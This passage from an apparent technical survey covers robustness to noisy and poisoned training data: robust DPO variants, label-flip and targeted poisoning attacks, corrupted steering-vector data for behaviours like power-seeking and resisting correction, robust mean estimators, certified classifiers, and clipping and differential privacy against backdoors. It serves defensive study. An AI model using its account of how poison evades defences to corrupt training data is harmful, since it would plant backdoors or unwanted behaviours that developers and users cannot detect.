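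Robust methods can also change what a model learns when raters disagree and no label is wrong. If 70% of raters prefer one answer and 30% the other, DPO trains the model to prefer the first with a probability of 70%. Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 pushes the model toward certainty, while DPO-PRO makes it less certain than the raters. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that Hölder-DPO treats minority opinions as noise, and they consider it unsuitable for uses such as deliberation, where minority views matter.

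A correct but unusual preference can also have a margin of −4. Suppose raters usually prefer detailed answers, but in a few pairs they prefer a short answer because it is safer in that setting. If the model learns the general rule first, these pairs get a weight of 0.0003 and have almost no effect on its training.

The order of learning matters for wrong labels too. At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so every margin is 0 and every pair has the same weight. A mislabeled pair loses its influence only after the correctly labeled majority has pushed its margin below zero. If the model memorizes the wrong label first, the margin becomes positive and the pair looks correctly labeled.

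### Results with random flips

In the most controlled test, Fujisawa and colleagues used GPT-2-large to generate four continuations of each film review's opening and scored them with a sentiment classifier. They kept pairs with clearly different scores, which gave 10,000 training pairs with known correct labels. They then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels at random. Hölder-DPO had the highest average score at every noise level, and its score fell only slightly as the noise increased.

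They also tested Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, which has 2.8 billion parameters, on assistant dialogues from Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's HH dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue in which GPT-4's answers replace poor ones. Hölder-DPO again did best, and it found the flipped labels almost perfectly. Golden HH may make flipped labels easier to find than usual. If GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers but few of the rejected ones, a flipped pair stands out by its style.

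The researchers trained the largest models, Ministral-8B and Mistral NeMo-12B, on multilingual conversations with 40% of the labels flipped. The table shows the share of test prompts on which a judge model chose the trained model's answer over the dataset's preferred answer.

| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Noise-corrected | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
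| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Hölder-DPO gained about 5 points over DPO and 2 to 3 points over Dr. DPO. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that Fujisawa and colleagues call GPT-4, and they give no error bars for this comparison. The noise-corrected loss did no better than DPO even though the labels were flipped at random, as its theory requires, possibly because models of this size can memorize individual pairs.

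### Estimating how many labels are wrong

After training, Hölder-DPO estimates the share of correct labels as

ξ = (average of σ(g)) · (sum of σ(g)^γ) / (sum of σ(g)^(1+γ))

If σ(g) is 1 for every correct pair and 0 for every wrong one, the two sums are equal and ξ equals the share of correct pairs. The program then marks the pairs with the lowest σ(g) as mislabeled, up to the estimated number. Fujisawa and colleagues give the noise estimate as min{0, 1 − ξ}. Since ξ is never above 1, this would always be zero, so "min" appears to be a typo for "max".

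On the film reviews, the estimate was accurate up to 20% noise and then leveled off. The next table shows how the estimate depended on γ when 40% of the labels were wrong. The last column can be derived from the two before it.

| γ | Average score | Estimated noise | Marked pairs that were wrong | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
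| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

The default setting, γ = 2, missed almost half of the wrong labels but marked only about 170 of the 6,000 correct pairs. With γ = 6, the estimate was close to the truth, but the program marked about 690 correct pairs. A developer who doesn't know the true noise rate cannot tell which setting is right.

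On the original Anthropic HH data, the estimated noise rate with Phi-2 was about 25%, in line with earlier reports of more than 25% inconsistent feedback. But the estimate measures how unevenly the model's probabilities are spread, so disagreement also raises it. Suppose every label is an honest opinion, every comparison divides raters 70 to 30, and the model's probabilities match those shares. The formula with γ = 2 then gives a noise rate of 14%. If training pushes the model all the way to the majority view, the formula gives 30% and the program marks every minority opinion as a mistake.

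Among the pairs that Hölder-DPO marked as mislabeled in Anthropic HH, one has a user asking how to snort cocaine, and another has a user asking where to hide a camera or tracker in someone's belongings. Both answers in each pair offer help, and the rater chose the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues call these labels flipped because the other answer is more helpful. But the dataset covers harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and a rater judging harm could reasonably have made the same choice. Deleting such pairs may therefore remove correct safety judgments.

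Removing the marked pairs raised the win rates of all the methods, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. The marked pairs therefore did more harm than good in training by the judge's standard, but some of them may have had correct labels.

### Flips chosen by an attacker

Yang, Xu and Lai study an attacker who chooses up to K labels to flip. They analyze log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features ψ(x, y), minus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Let v be the feature difference ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l). The gradient of a pair is −β·σ(−g)·v before a flip and β·σ(g)·v after it. Because σ(g) + σ(−g) = 1, the flip changes the gradient by βv for any setting of the parameters.

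Before training starts, the defender can therefore compute how much damage a flipped label could do. The score β‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v, is the same whether or not someone has flipped the label. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest, without identifying which labels are wrong. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but reduces their weights, most for the highest scores.

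With N pairs in total and δ for the highest score that remains, Yang, Xu and Lai prove that the average gradient differs from that of clean, untrimmed data by at most

trimming bias + Kδ/(N − K)

The trimming bias is the error from removing correctly labeled pairs, and the second term bounds the effect of the flipped labels that remain after trimming. The trimming bias is at most (Kδ + the sum of the K highest scores)/N.

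For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 2, the others have a score of 0.5, and K is 100. Without a defense, an attacker can shift the average gradient by up to 0.2. Trimming limits the surviving attack to 0.056, but the bound on the bias is 0.25. This bound includes the sum of the K highest scores divided by N, so it is never smaller than the largest possible shift without a defense. The score-based guarantee therefore can't show that trimming helps. Whether trimming helps depends on the actual bias, which can be much smaller than its bound.

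The researchers used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset drawn from Reddit, with 384 features from a small text encoder. They flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs with the highest scores, or to steer training toward a policy the attacker chose. The targeted attack picked flips one at a time so that they would together bring the gradient at the target policy close to zero. It was designed to change the policy as a whole and did not plant a backdoor.

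The next table compares the policy that DPO learns from clean labels with each trained policy. It gives the average KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, over 100 candidate answers for each test prompt. Some versions add a penalty for moving away from the reference parameters. WDPO is a distributionally robust method that penalizes sensitivity to small changes in the features.

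| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Highest-score flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Noise-corrected | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
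| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018 when the attacker flipped the pairs with the highest scores. This is the best case for Trim-K, because it removes exactly those pairs. The remaining 0.018 comes from the lost data, since trimming the same pairs from clean data gave the same divergence. In the clean column, the defender knows there is no attack and sets K to 0.

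Against the targeted attack, Trim-K without the penalty did worse than DPO. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with about 28,000 correct ones. The penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K reduced it by another 9%. WDPO did slightly better than the two combined, but its policy was almost as far from the clean one even without an attack.

The noise-corrected loss, which was given the true flip rate, worked best against random flips. This differs from its result on the larger language models, perhaps because a policy with 384 parameters cannot memorize 160,000 pairs. Against targeted flips, it was almost four times as far from the clean policy as DPO was. Its correction assumes that flips are independent of content, but the attacker chose them by content.

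Dr. DPO failed about as badly. It gives more weight to pairs that the model already fits, and Yang, Xu and Lai note that these can be the attacker's pairs. Hölder-DPO might fail in the same way, since it also gives little weight to labels that contradict the model, but this comparison did not include it. Its good results with randomly flipped labels are not evidence that it can resist flips chosen by an attacker.

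### When the defense costs more than the attack

A 30% attack is severe, and Yang, Xu and Lai describe it as a stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. They also ran smaller targeted attacks on 6,000 pairs each from SHP, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from an AI model. The table shows the divergence over the two answers in each test pair, so its numbers can't be compared with those for 100 candidates.

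| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 10% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic HH | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic HH | 10% | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| Anthropic HH | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
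| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 10% | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

With 5% of the labels wrong, the penalty at least doubled the divergence in all three datasets, so the defense did more damage than the attack. At 30%, the penalty helped a great deal, but adding Trim-K made almost no difference. In another test, with 20% of the labels flipped, the researchers chose K by comparing each policy with the clean one, which a real defender could not do. When they used Trim-K without the penalty, removing nothing worked best in eight of nine runs.

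The theory also does not extend to language models whose internal features change during training. In such a model, the effect of a flip depends on the current parameters, so a pair's score may start low and rise later. Yang, Xu and Lai tested a small network with eight hidden units on top of fixed features, again with 30% targeted flips. The divergence was 0.213 with DPO, 0.141 with the penalty alone and 0.115 with the penalty and Trim-K. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106. In a full language model, each recomputation would require gradients for both answers in every pair.

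## Robust averages of a fixed model's activations

The damage scores for flipped preference labels hold only while a model's internal features stay fixed, as they do in some uses of a foundation model. In these uses, the developer freezes the model, runs examples through it and learns only an average of its activations, the vectors that the network computes on the way to its output. No other use of a large model comes as close to the setting of the theorems on robust means. There is no loss surface on which training could stop in the wrong place, and a bad example can only move the average, not change how the model represents the good examples.

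### Steering vectors

A steering vector is the difference between two average activations. Let h(y) be the activation at a chosen layer when the model processes a text y. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) defines the vector as

v = (average of h over texts that show a behavior) − (average of h over texts that do not)

To strengthen the behavior, the developer adds αv to the activations at that layer while the model writes, where α sets the strength. A negative α weakens the behavior. The texts usually come in pairs. In the datasets that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses, both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, one with the answer that matches the behavior and the other with the answer that doesn't. Averaging over hundreds of varied pairs reduces the noise in the vector, according to *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive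 Activation Addition* (2023).

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of the pairs are bad. They used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and Mistral and OLMo models with 7 billion each. They tested six behaviors: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, trying to survive and resisting correction. For each behavior, they computed the vector from 800 pairs and evaluated it on 200 more, measuring how far it moved the model's logits toward the matching answers.

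They corrupted the pairs by replacing them with random characters, swapping the two labels, or substituting pairs meant for another behavior. If a share ε of the pairs is random text, those pairs contribute nothing to the difference on average, so a plain average shrinks the steering vector from v to (1 − ε)v. Swapped pairs contribute −v on average, which leaves (1 − 2ε)v. Pairs for a behavior with steering vector w give (1 − ε)v + εw.

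The next table applies these formulas with ε = 30%, unit vectors v and w, and two cosine similarities between v and w taken from the experiments. Data for resisting correction is directed away from the vector for coordinating with other AIs (cosine similarity −0.67), while data for seeking power is directed nearly the same way (0.80).

| Corruption | Component along v | Cosine similarity with v | Component along w, clean → corrupted |
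|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.70 | 1 | – |
| Swapped labels | 0.40 | 1 | – |
| Another behavior, opposed | 0.50 | 0.91 | −0.67 → −0.17 |
| Another behavior, similar | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.80 → 0.86 |

The measured vectors behaved much like this. Random text and swapped labels mainly shortened the vector, whereas data for another behavior also turned it.

Steering withstood all three kinds of corruption in up to about 10% to 20% of the pairs. Beyond that, random text still did little harm, but swapped labels substantially weakened steering in most cases. Part of this weakening occurred because Anderson and colleagues chose α for the clean vector and kept it fixed. A developer can compensate by retuning α if corruption has only shortened the vector.

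Tuning does not help against data for another behavior, since the vector points the wrong way. When the intended and injected behaviors were opposed, the corrupted vector usually steered less toward the intended behavior and more toward the injected one, although in some tests the two larger models did not pick up the injected behavior. When the behaviors were similar, the injected data sometimes improved steering toward the intended behavior, so a developer who checks only that behavior could miss the attack. Scores on a short general knowledge test also barely changed.

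### The Lee and Valiant estimator

Since the vector depends on the data only through two means, a developer can replace each with a robust mean and leave everything else as it is. The estimator that worked best comes from Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*:

1. Compute a rough center κ from part of the data. To do this, split that part into groups, average each group, and take the median of the group averages in every coordinate.
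2. Find the t points farthest from κ and drop them, along with the points used in step 1.
3. Return κ + (1/n)·Σ(xᵢ − κ), where the sum covers the remaining points and n counts all of them.

The sum is divided by n, so a dropped point counts as if it lay at the center. Anderson and colleagues describe the method more loosely, saying that it gives points outside a central region less weight the farther out they lie.

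Lee and Valiant prove their theorem for clean data with heavy tails, not data that an adversary has altered. Even for clean data, their stated constants, which they did not try to reduce, require at least about 28 billion samples. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for 800 pairs, and the evidence for using the estimator here is experimental.

When random text corrupted up to 30% of the pairs, steering with the estimator was indistinguishable from steering with only the good pairs. With swapped labels, it came close to clean performance except at 40% corruption. In all three models, it also removed most of the effect of data for an opposed behavior. On uncorrupted data, it barely reduced performance.

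The robust estimator was unreliable when the injected behavior resembled the intended one. It usually reduced the unwanted behavior, but often also slightly weakened the intended one. When the researchers injected power-seeking data into the wealth-seeking pairs, the robust vector was closer to the power-seeking direction than the plain average was, because the estimator had treated the good activations as outliers.

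A short calculation suggests how this can happen. Suppose the good and bad points have the same total variance, their means are a distance s apart, and the center lies at the mean of the mixture. The center is then εs from the good mean and (1 − ε)s from the bad one, so a bad point's squared distance from the center exceeds a good point's by (1 − 2ε)s² on average. This gap is 0.8s² at 10% corruption but only 0.2s² at 40%, which fits the estimator's weaker results at 40%. If the groups lie close together, s² is small, and a slightly larger spread among the good points is enough to put them farther from the center on average, so the estimator drops them first.

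### Fewer examples than dimensions

Most of the other robust means that Anderson and colleagues tried gave nearly the same result as the plain average. They tested the median of group averages on its own, trimming in each coordinate, and quantum entropy scoring. Quantum entropy scoring, which is related to the filter algorithm and scores points along all high-variance directions at once, often found no outliers. Taking a robust mean of the differences within pairs, instead of one mean for each side, did not consistently help either.

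One reason is that the experiments had only 800 examples, far fewer than the filter's theorem requires. The theorem requires about d/ε² examples, and the activations of the 7-billion-parameter models have d = 4,096 dimensions, so for ε = 10% it requires roughly 410,000.

Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, show how such a shortage breaks a filter. Take n clean points from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in every direction. In a small sample, some direction has a much larger variance by chance, up to about

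(1 + √(d/n))²

With d = 4,096 and n = 800, this is 10.6. The original filter, set for 10% contamination, treats any value above a limit of about 1.7 as a sign of poison, so it would keep removing good points until few were left. In a simulation with 500 points in 500 dimensions and 10% contamination, the original filter had an error of 13.5, compared with 2.5 for the plain mean. Adding the missing √(d/n) term to the limit cut the error to 1.07, about what the clean points alone would give.

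The corrected limit also makes the filter less sensitive. For 800 points in 4,096 dimensions, the limit is about 13, so poisoned points can add a lot of variance without triggering the filter. This may partly explain why quantum entropy scoring found no outliers in the steering data.

More data did not solve the problem. When Anderson and colleagues repeated some tests with 8,068 training examples, about twice the number of dimensions, corruption still did damage, and the Lee and Valiant estimator still removed only part of it. Although 8,068 is far below 410,000, the researchers also attribute the results to real activations not following the normal distribution that many of these methods assume.

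The best method also varies with the kind of data. Anderson and Phillips took four language models' vectors for the word "field" in 400 sentences about farmland and replaced up to 45% of them with vectors for "field" in the sense of a subject of study. Quantum entropy scoring, with a cap on how many points it could remove, almost exactly recovered the clean mean for all four models. A simplified Lee and Valiant estimator did nearly as well. It did worse on image features, and in simulations where the bad points formed a cluster about as far from the center as the good ones, it was no better than the plain mean. A developer with no clean data for comparison can't easily tell which estimator to trust.

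Accidental outliers can be much easier to handle. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in four of 19 models, a few tokens with extremely long activations made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. Trimmed means and coordinate-wise medians gave essentially the same result as the geometric median. Classical robust estimators were built for such extreme outliers, whereas the bad pairs in the steering data produce activations of more ordinary size.

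### A guarantee for a handful of examples

Trimming can give a guarantee with very little data if it works on distances, which are single numbers, instead of on vectors with thousands of dimensions. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in LeFCert, a classifier built on a frozen model such as CLIP, which maps images and captions to vectors in the same space. The user supplies K labeled examples of each class. LeFCert measures the distance from a new image to each example and picks the class with the lowest score.

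To score a class, the program sorts the K distances, p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K, drops the M smallest and the M largest, and adds up the rest:

R = p_(M+1) + … + p_(K−M)

Suppose an attacker replaces T of the class's examples, with T no larger than M. At least K − T of the original distances remain. Removing T numbers from a sorted list moves each later number forward by at most T places, so the j-th smallest remaining distance is at most p_(j+T). Putting new numbers into the list can only lower the j-th smallest value or leave it unchanged. The new score is therefore at most

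p_(M+1+T) + … + p_(K−M+T)

By the same argument in the other direction, the score is at least p_(M+1−T) + … + p_(K−M−T). Both bounds contain only clean distances, however extreme the poison is. The attack cannot change the prediction if, for every way of dividing the poisoned examples between classes, the predicted class's upper bound stays below every other class's lower bound.

For example, let K = 10 and M = 4, so that only the fifth and sixth smallest distances count. The right class has distances 0.20, 0.22, …, 0.38, and a wrong class has 0.50, 0.52, …, 0.68. Their scores are 0.58 and 1.18. Four poisoned examples can raise the first score no higher than 0.74 or lower the second no lower than 1.02, so the prediction doesn't change. With plain sums, the scores would be 2.9 and 5.9. Cosine distances can be as large as 2, so moving two of the right class's examples to that distance could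 raise its sum to about 6.5 and change the prediction.

LeFCert adds a second term based on the class's name. This term multiplies the distance between the new image and the name's vector by a trimmed average of the distances between the examples and that vector, and the same bounds apply. Without it, LeFCert is the same as the earlier *FCert* (2024). The table shows accuracy in percent with five classes and ten examples per class. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose labels provably can't be changed by any attack of the given size.

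| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1 poisoned | Certified, 3 poisoned | Certified, 5 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88 | 84 | 72 | 0 |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98 | 98 | 96 | 0 |
| tieredImageNet | FCert | 92 | 88 | 70 | 0 |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert | 98 | 96 | 92 | 0 |
| CUB200-2011 (birds) | FCert | 96 | 88 | 66 | 0 |
| CUB200-2011 (birds) | LeFCert | 96 | 94 | 84 | 0 |

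Each figure comes from only 50 test images, so one image changes it by 2 percentage points. In a test on 500 images from CIFAR-FS, LeFCert's certified accuracy with four poisoned examples was 90% and FCert's was 37%. Much of LeFCert's strength therefore comes from the class names, which the attacker can't alter, rather than from trimming alone.

The guarantee no longer holds with five poisoned examples because the attacker can put all five into one class, where they make up half of the examples. M can be at most 4, so trimming may leave at least one poisoned distance. A variant that assumes the attacker can make only tiny changes to each image certified 48% of tieredImageNet images against seven poisoned examples, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-FS was only 68%.

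The bounds apply to each test image separately, including one that carries a trigger. If the program certifies its prediction for a triggered image, no backdoor planted through T examples can have caused that prediction. The theorems about average loss do not guarantee this. The certificate assumes that the frozen model is sound, so it would not reveal a backdoor that entered CLIP during pretraining.

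### From activations to weights

LeFCert's proof depends on counting how many distances an attacker can change. Because the encoder is frozen, replacing T examples changes at most T distances. If the developer fine-tunes the encoder on the same examples, a single poisoned example can change the weights and therefore every distance, leaving no clean distances from which to build the bounds.

Steering vectors' tolerance of 10% or 20% corruption does not carry over to training either. A steering vector adds the same shift for every prompt, so it cannot store a separate response to a rare trigger. Its error follows the formula (1 − ε)v + εw and depends on the share of bad pairs, so adding good pairs dilutes the bad ones. Trained weights can store a separate response to a trigger, and the pretraining backdoors of Souly and colleagues did not need more poisoned documents when the corpus was larger.

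A robust mean of gradients would also have to work on vectors that change at every training step, partly because of poison that earlier steps let through. The steering experiments computed just two means, each only once, from the activations of a fixed model that bad examples could not alter, and most robust estimators still failed to improve on the plain average. This is a reason to doubt that the same estimators, unmodified, would work on gradients, though Anderson and colleagues did not test that.

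## Clipping each example's gradient

Clipping limits a gradient's length without determining whether it is an outlier, as a robust mean must. Training programs for large models often clip gradients, but usually after averaging them over the batch, so the limit does not apply to individual examples.

### Batch clipping and per-example clipping

Let g₁, …, g_B be the gradients of the B examples in a batch, and let ḡ be their average. Batch clipping replaces ḡ with

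ḡ · min(1, C/‖ḡ‖)

where C is the maximum length. This multiplies every example's contribution by the same factor. The average keeps its direction, and a poisoned example keeps its share of it. Per-example clipping shortens the gradients before averaging them:

(1/B) · Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖)

No example can then contribute more than C/B. Suppose a batch has 99 clean gradients of length 1, all in the same direction, and one poisoned gradient of length 100 at a right angle to them. With C = 1, the averages are:

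| Method | Clean direction | Poisoned direction |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Batch clipping | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Per-example clipping | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Batch clipping limits how far a whole batch can move the parameters. With step size a, replacing one example changes the step by at most 2aC under batch clipping and at most 2aC/B under per-example clipping. When several organizations train a model together, the program can also clip each participant's whole update.

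Developers adopted batch clipping for reasons other than defending against bad data. *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a widely used way to keep very large gradients from disrupting training. *Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training* proves that it can also speed up convergence. Batch clipping does not guarantee stability, since the language models that diverged on noisy text all used it.

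With clipping threshold C and batch size B, fifty poisoned examples that pull in the same direction can still contribute 50C/B to the average gradient, and clipping leaves a poisoned gradient shorter than C unchanged. In mean estimation, if C is smaller than every point's distance from the estimate, every point has the same influence on the estimate. Training then converges to the geometric median, whose error can still reach order ε√d in d dimensions when a fraction ε of the points is poisoned.

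### Clipping as a change of loss

Menon and colleagues show when clipping amounts to using a Huber-type loss. Suppose a linear classifier trains on one example at a time, with input x and label y = +1 or −1. Its margin is m = y(θ·x), and its logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The gradient has length σ(−m)·‖x‖, where σ(−m) is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. Clipping the gradient's length at C therefore caps the factor σ(−m) at C/‖x‖. The clipped gradient is the same as the gradient of a loss that follows the logistic curve until its steepness reaches C/‖x‖ and then continues as a straight line. If all inputs have the same length, the cutoff is the same for every example, as in Huber's loss.

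Clipping each example's gradient limits the influence of extreme inputs but does not solve the problem of label noise. Menon and colleagues prove that, for any cutoff, there is a dataset that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but if some of its labels are flipped at random, the linear classifier that minimizes the Huber-type loss does no better than guessing.

The loss is still convex, so the penalty for a wrong label keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. With 45% of labels flipped, the average logistic loss on an example is lowest at a margin of only 0.2. A linear classifier may misclassify some examples to keep the margins of others small.

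Menon and colleagues' remedy is to clip a different part of the gradient. The derivative of −log p with respect to the label's probability p is −1/p, and they cap its size at τ. The resulting loss is

−log p if p > 1/τ; 1 + log τ − τp otherwise

When the model gives a label a probability p below 1/τ, the gradient of the clipped loss is τp times the cross-entropy gradient, so the loss is redescending. With τ = 10, a label with a probability of 1% gets a weight τp of 0.1. Generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7 gives the same label a weight of 0.04.

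The next table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 classifiers after random label flips. The clipped version uses batch clipping with a maximum length of 0.1.

| Data and share of labels flipped | Cross-entropy | With batch clipping | Generalized cross-entropy | Menon and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 92.4 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 61.4 | 56.7 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
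| CIFAR-10, 60% | 40.6 | 44.2 | 60.0 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-100, none | 66.6 | 28.8 | 70.1 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 29.9 | 14.7 | 52.0 | 44.4 |

Batch clipping helped only in the third row. Its maximum was probably too low, since clipping more than halved accuracy on clean CIFAR-100. The theorem does not explain these results directly, because batch clipping shortens each example's gradient by a factor that depends on the other examples in the batch. Menon and colleagues also expect real data and nonlinear models to suffer less than their worst case. They did not test per-example clipping on these networks.

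### Adam and sign-based updates

Other common training rules also limit the size of a step. A sign-based update moves each parameter up or down by the learning rate, a, depending on the sign of its averaged gradient. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, then multiplies the result by a. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, a sudden gradient after a long run of zeros moves the parameter by about 3.2a in that step, however large the gradient is.

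Both rules act on the batch's average gradient. Suppose 99 examples have a gradient of +1 for some parameter and one poisoned example has −100. The average is −0.01, so a sign-based update takes a full step in the poisoned example's direction, the same step it would take if all 100 gradients were negative. Clipping each example's gradient to a magnitude of 1 before averaging would make the average +0.98 and reverse the step.

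### The guarantee from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example. A randomized training program satisfies it with parameters ε_p and δ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

P[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^(ε_p) · P[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) calls DP-SGD the most prominent way to achieve differential privacy. At each step, DP-SGD clips every example's gradient to length at most C, adds up the clipped gradients, and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation νC to each coordinate of the sum, where ν is called the noise multiplier. Because of the clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, and noise on a similar scale can hide the change.

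The same inequality limits poisoning. Start with a clean dataset and change k examples one at a time. Each change can raise the probability of a model in S by a factor of at most e^(ε_p), plus δ. With δ = 0, applying the inequality k times gives

P[model in S, k poisoned examples] ≤ e^(kε_p) · P[model in S, clean data]

A positive δ adds δ·(1 + e^(ε_p) + … + e^((k−1)ε_p)) to the right side.

Let S be the set of models that contain the attacker's backdoor, and suppose clean training produces such a model with a probability of one in a million. With ε_p = 2 and δ = 0, the guarantee is:

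| Poisoned examples | Factor | Highest possible probability of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 6 | about 163,000 | 16% |
| 7 | about 1.2 million | 100% |
| 250 | e^500, or about 10²¹⁷ | 100% |

With seven or more poisoned examples, the bound guarantees nothing. To keep the probability below 1% with 250 poisoned examples, ε_p would have to be about 0.037. The bound depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, so adding clean data does not improve it unless the developer also lowers ε_p.

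*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) derives a related limit on how much an attacker can reduce its average distance from its goal, under any nonnegative measure of that distance. With δ = 0, reducing it by 99% takes at least three poisoned examples at ε_p = 2 and at least 47 at ε_p = 0.1. The paper's attacks worked with enough poisoned examples, but did less damage than the theory allows.

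The guarantee compares a private model trained on poisoned data with a private model trained on clean data, and both can perform worse than a model trained without privacy.

### Private training against actual attacks

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) tested clipping and noise on small classifiers. It found that poisoned gradients tend to be longer than clean ones, so clipping should mostly affect the poisoned examples. In a backdoor example, however, this difference faded as the network learned the trigger.

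Clipping alone reduced the accuracy lost to random label flips from 2.8% to 1.1%, with 40 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. It did not help against an optimized attack of the same size, which lowered accuracy by 17.8% without clipping and by 21.7% with a strict limit. Of the attack's 4,320 poisoned images, 3,970 were copies of one image. Hong and colleagues consider such poison unrealistic, and a check for duplicates would find it, but it shows how an attacker can get around a limit on each example by repeating the same one.

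They also tried to make a classifier mislabel one chosen test input, using correctly labeled poison. On shopping records, clipping reduced the success rate of attacks with a single poisoned example from 46.6% to 9.3%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the rate from 50% to 21% but lowered the classifier's accuracy by almost half. Combining clipping with noise gave about the same protection on CIFAR-10 with a 15% loss of accuracy.

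Attacks that used several poisoned examples succeeded against the shopping classifier at least 94% of the time at every clipping limit. Tightening the limit from 8.0 to 0.1 only raised the average number of poisoned examples an attack needed from 1.08 to 5.43. Adding enough noise could cut the success rate to 7%, but the classifier then lost three quarters of its accuracy.

Training the original classifier with clipping and noise gave some protection when Hong and colleagues later retrained it on poisoned data with an ordinary optimizer. Single-example attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time, but attacks with several examples still always succeeded.

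Many of these settings offered no meaningful privacy, so Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, tested privacy and clipping separately. They used five mislabeled copies of a handwritten digit as poison and scaled the loss on that digit so that an ordinary model scores 0 after clean training and 1 after poisoned training. Private logistic regression without clipping had a median score of 9.2 at ε_p = 2 and 27.3 at ε_p = 0.5, so stronger privacy made the result worse. These scores include errors that the noise causes even without poison, which may account for much of the increase.

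Clipping without noise had a median score of 0.24 at C = 0.2, but 0.94 at C = 0.4 and 1.95 at C = 0.1. Even at the best setting, it beat ordinary training in only 60% of cases. Oprea and Jagielski conclude that clipping, rather than privacy itself, probably explains earlier successes. They leave open how well clipping would work against attacks designed to get around it.

The best result against backdoors comes from *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023). The attack added a small patch to some CIFAR-10 images from one class and labeled them as another. With half of the class poisoned, it succeeded 98.1% of the time against an undefended classifier with 91.2% accuracy. With 10% of the class poisoned, DP-SGD at ε_p = 2 held attack success to 1% or less, with 88.7% accuracy. Ten percent of the class is 500 images, for which the theoretical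 factor is e^1000, so the protection was much stronger than the theory guarantees.

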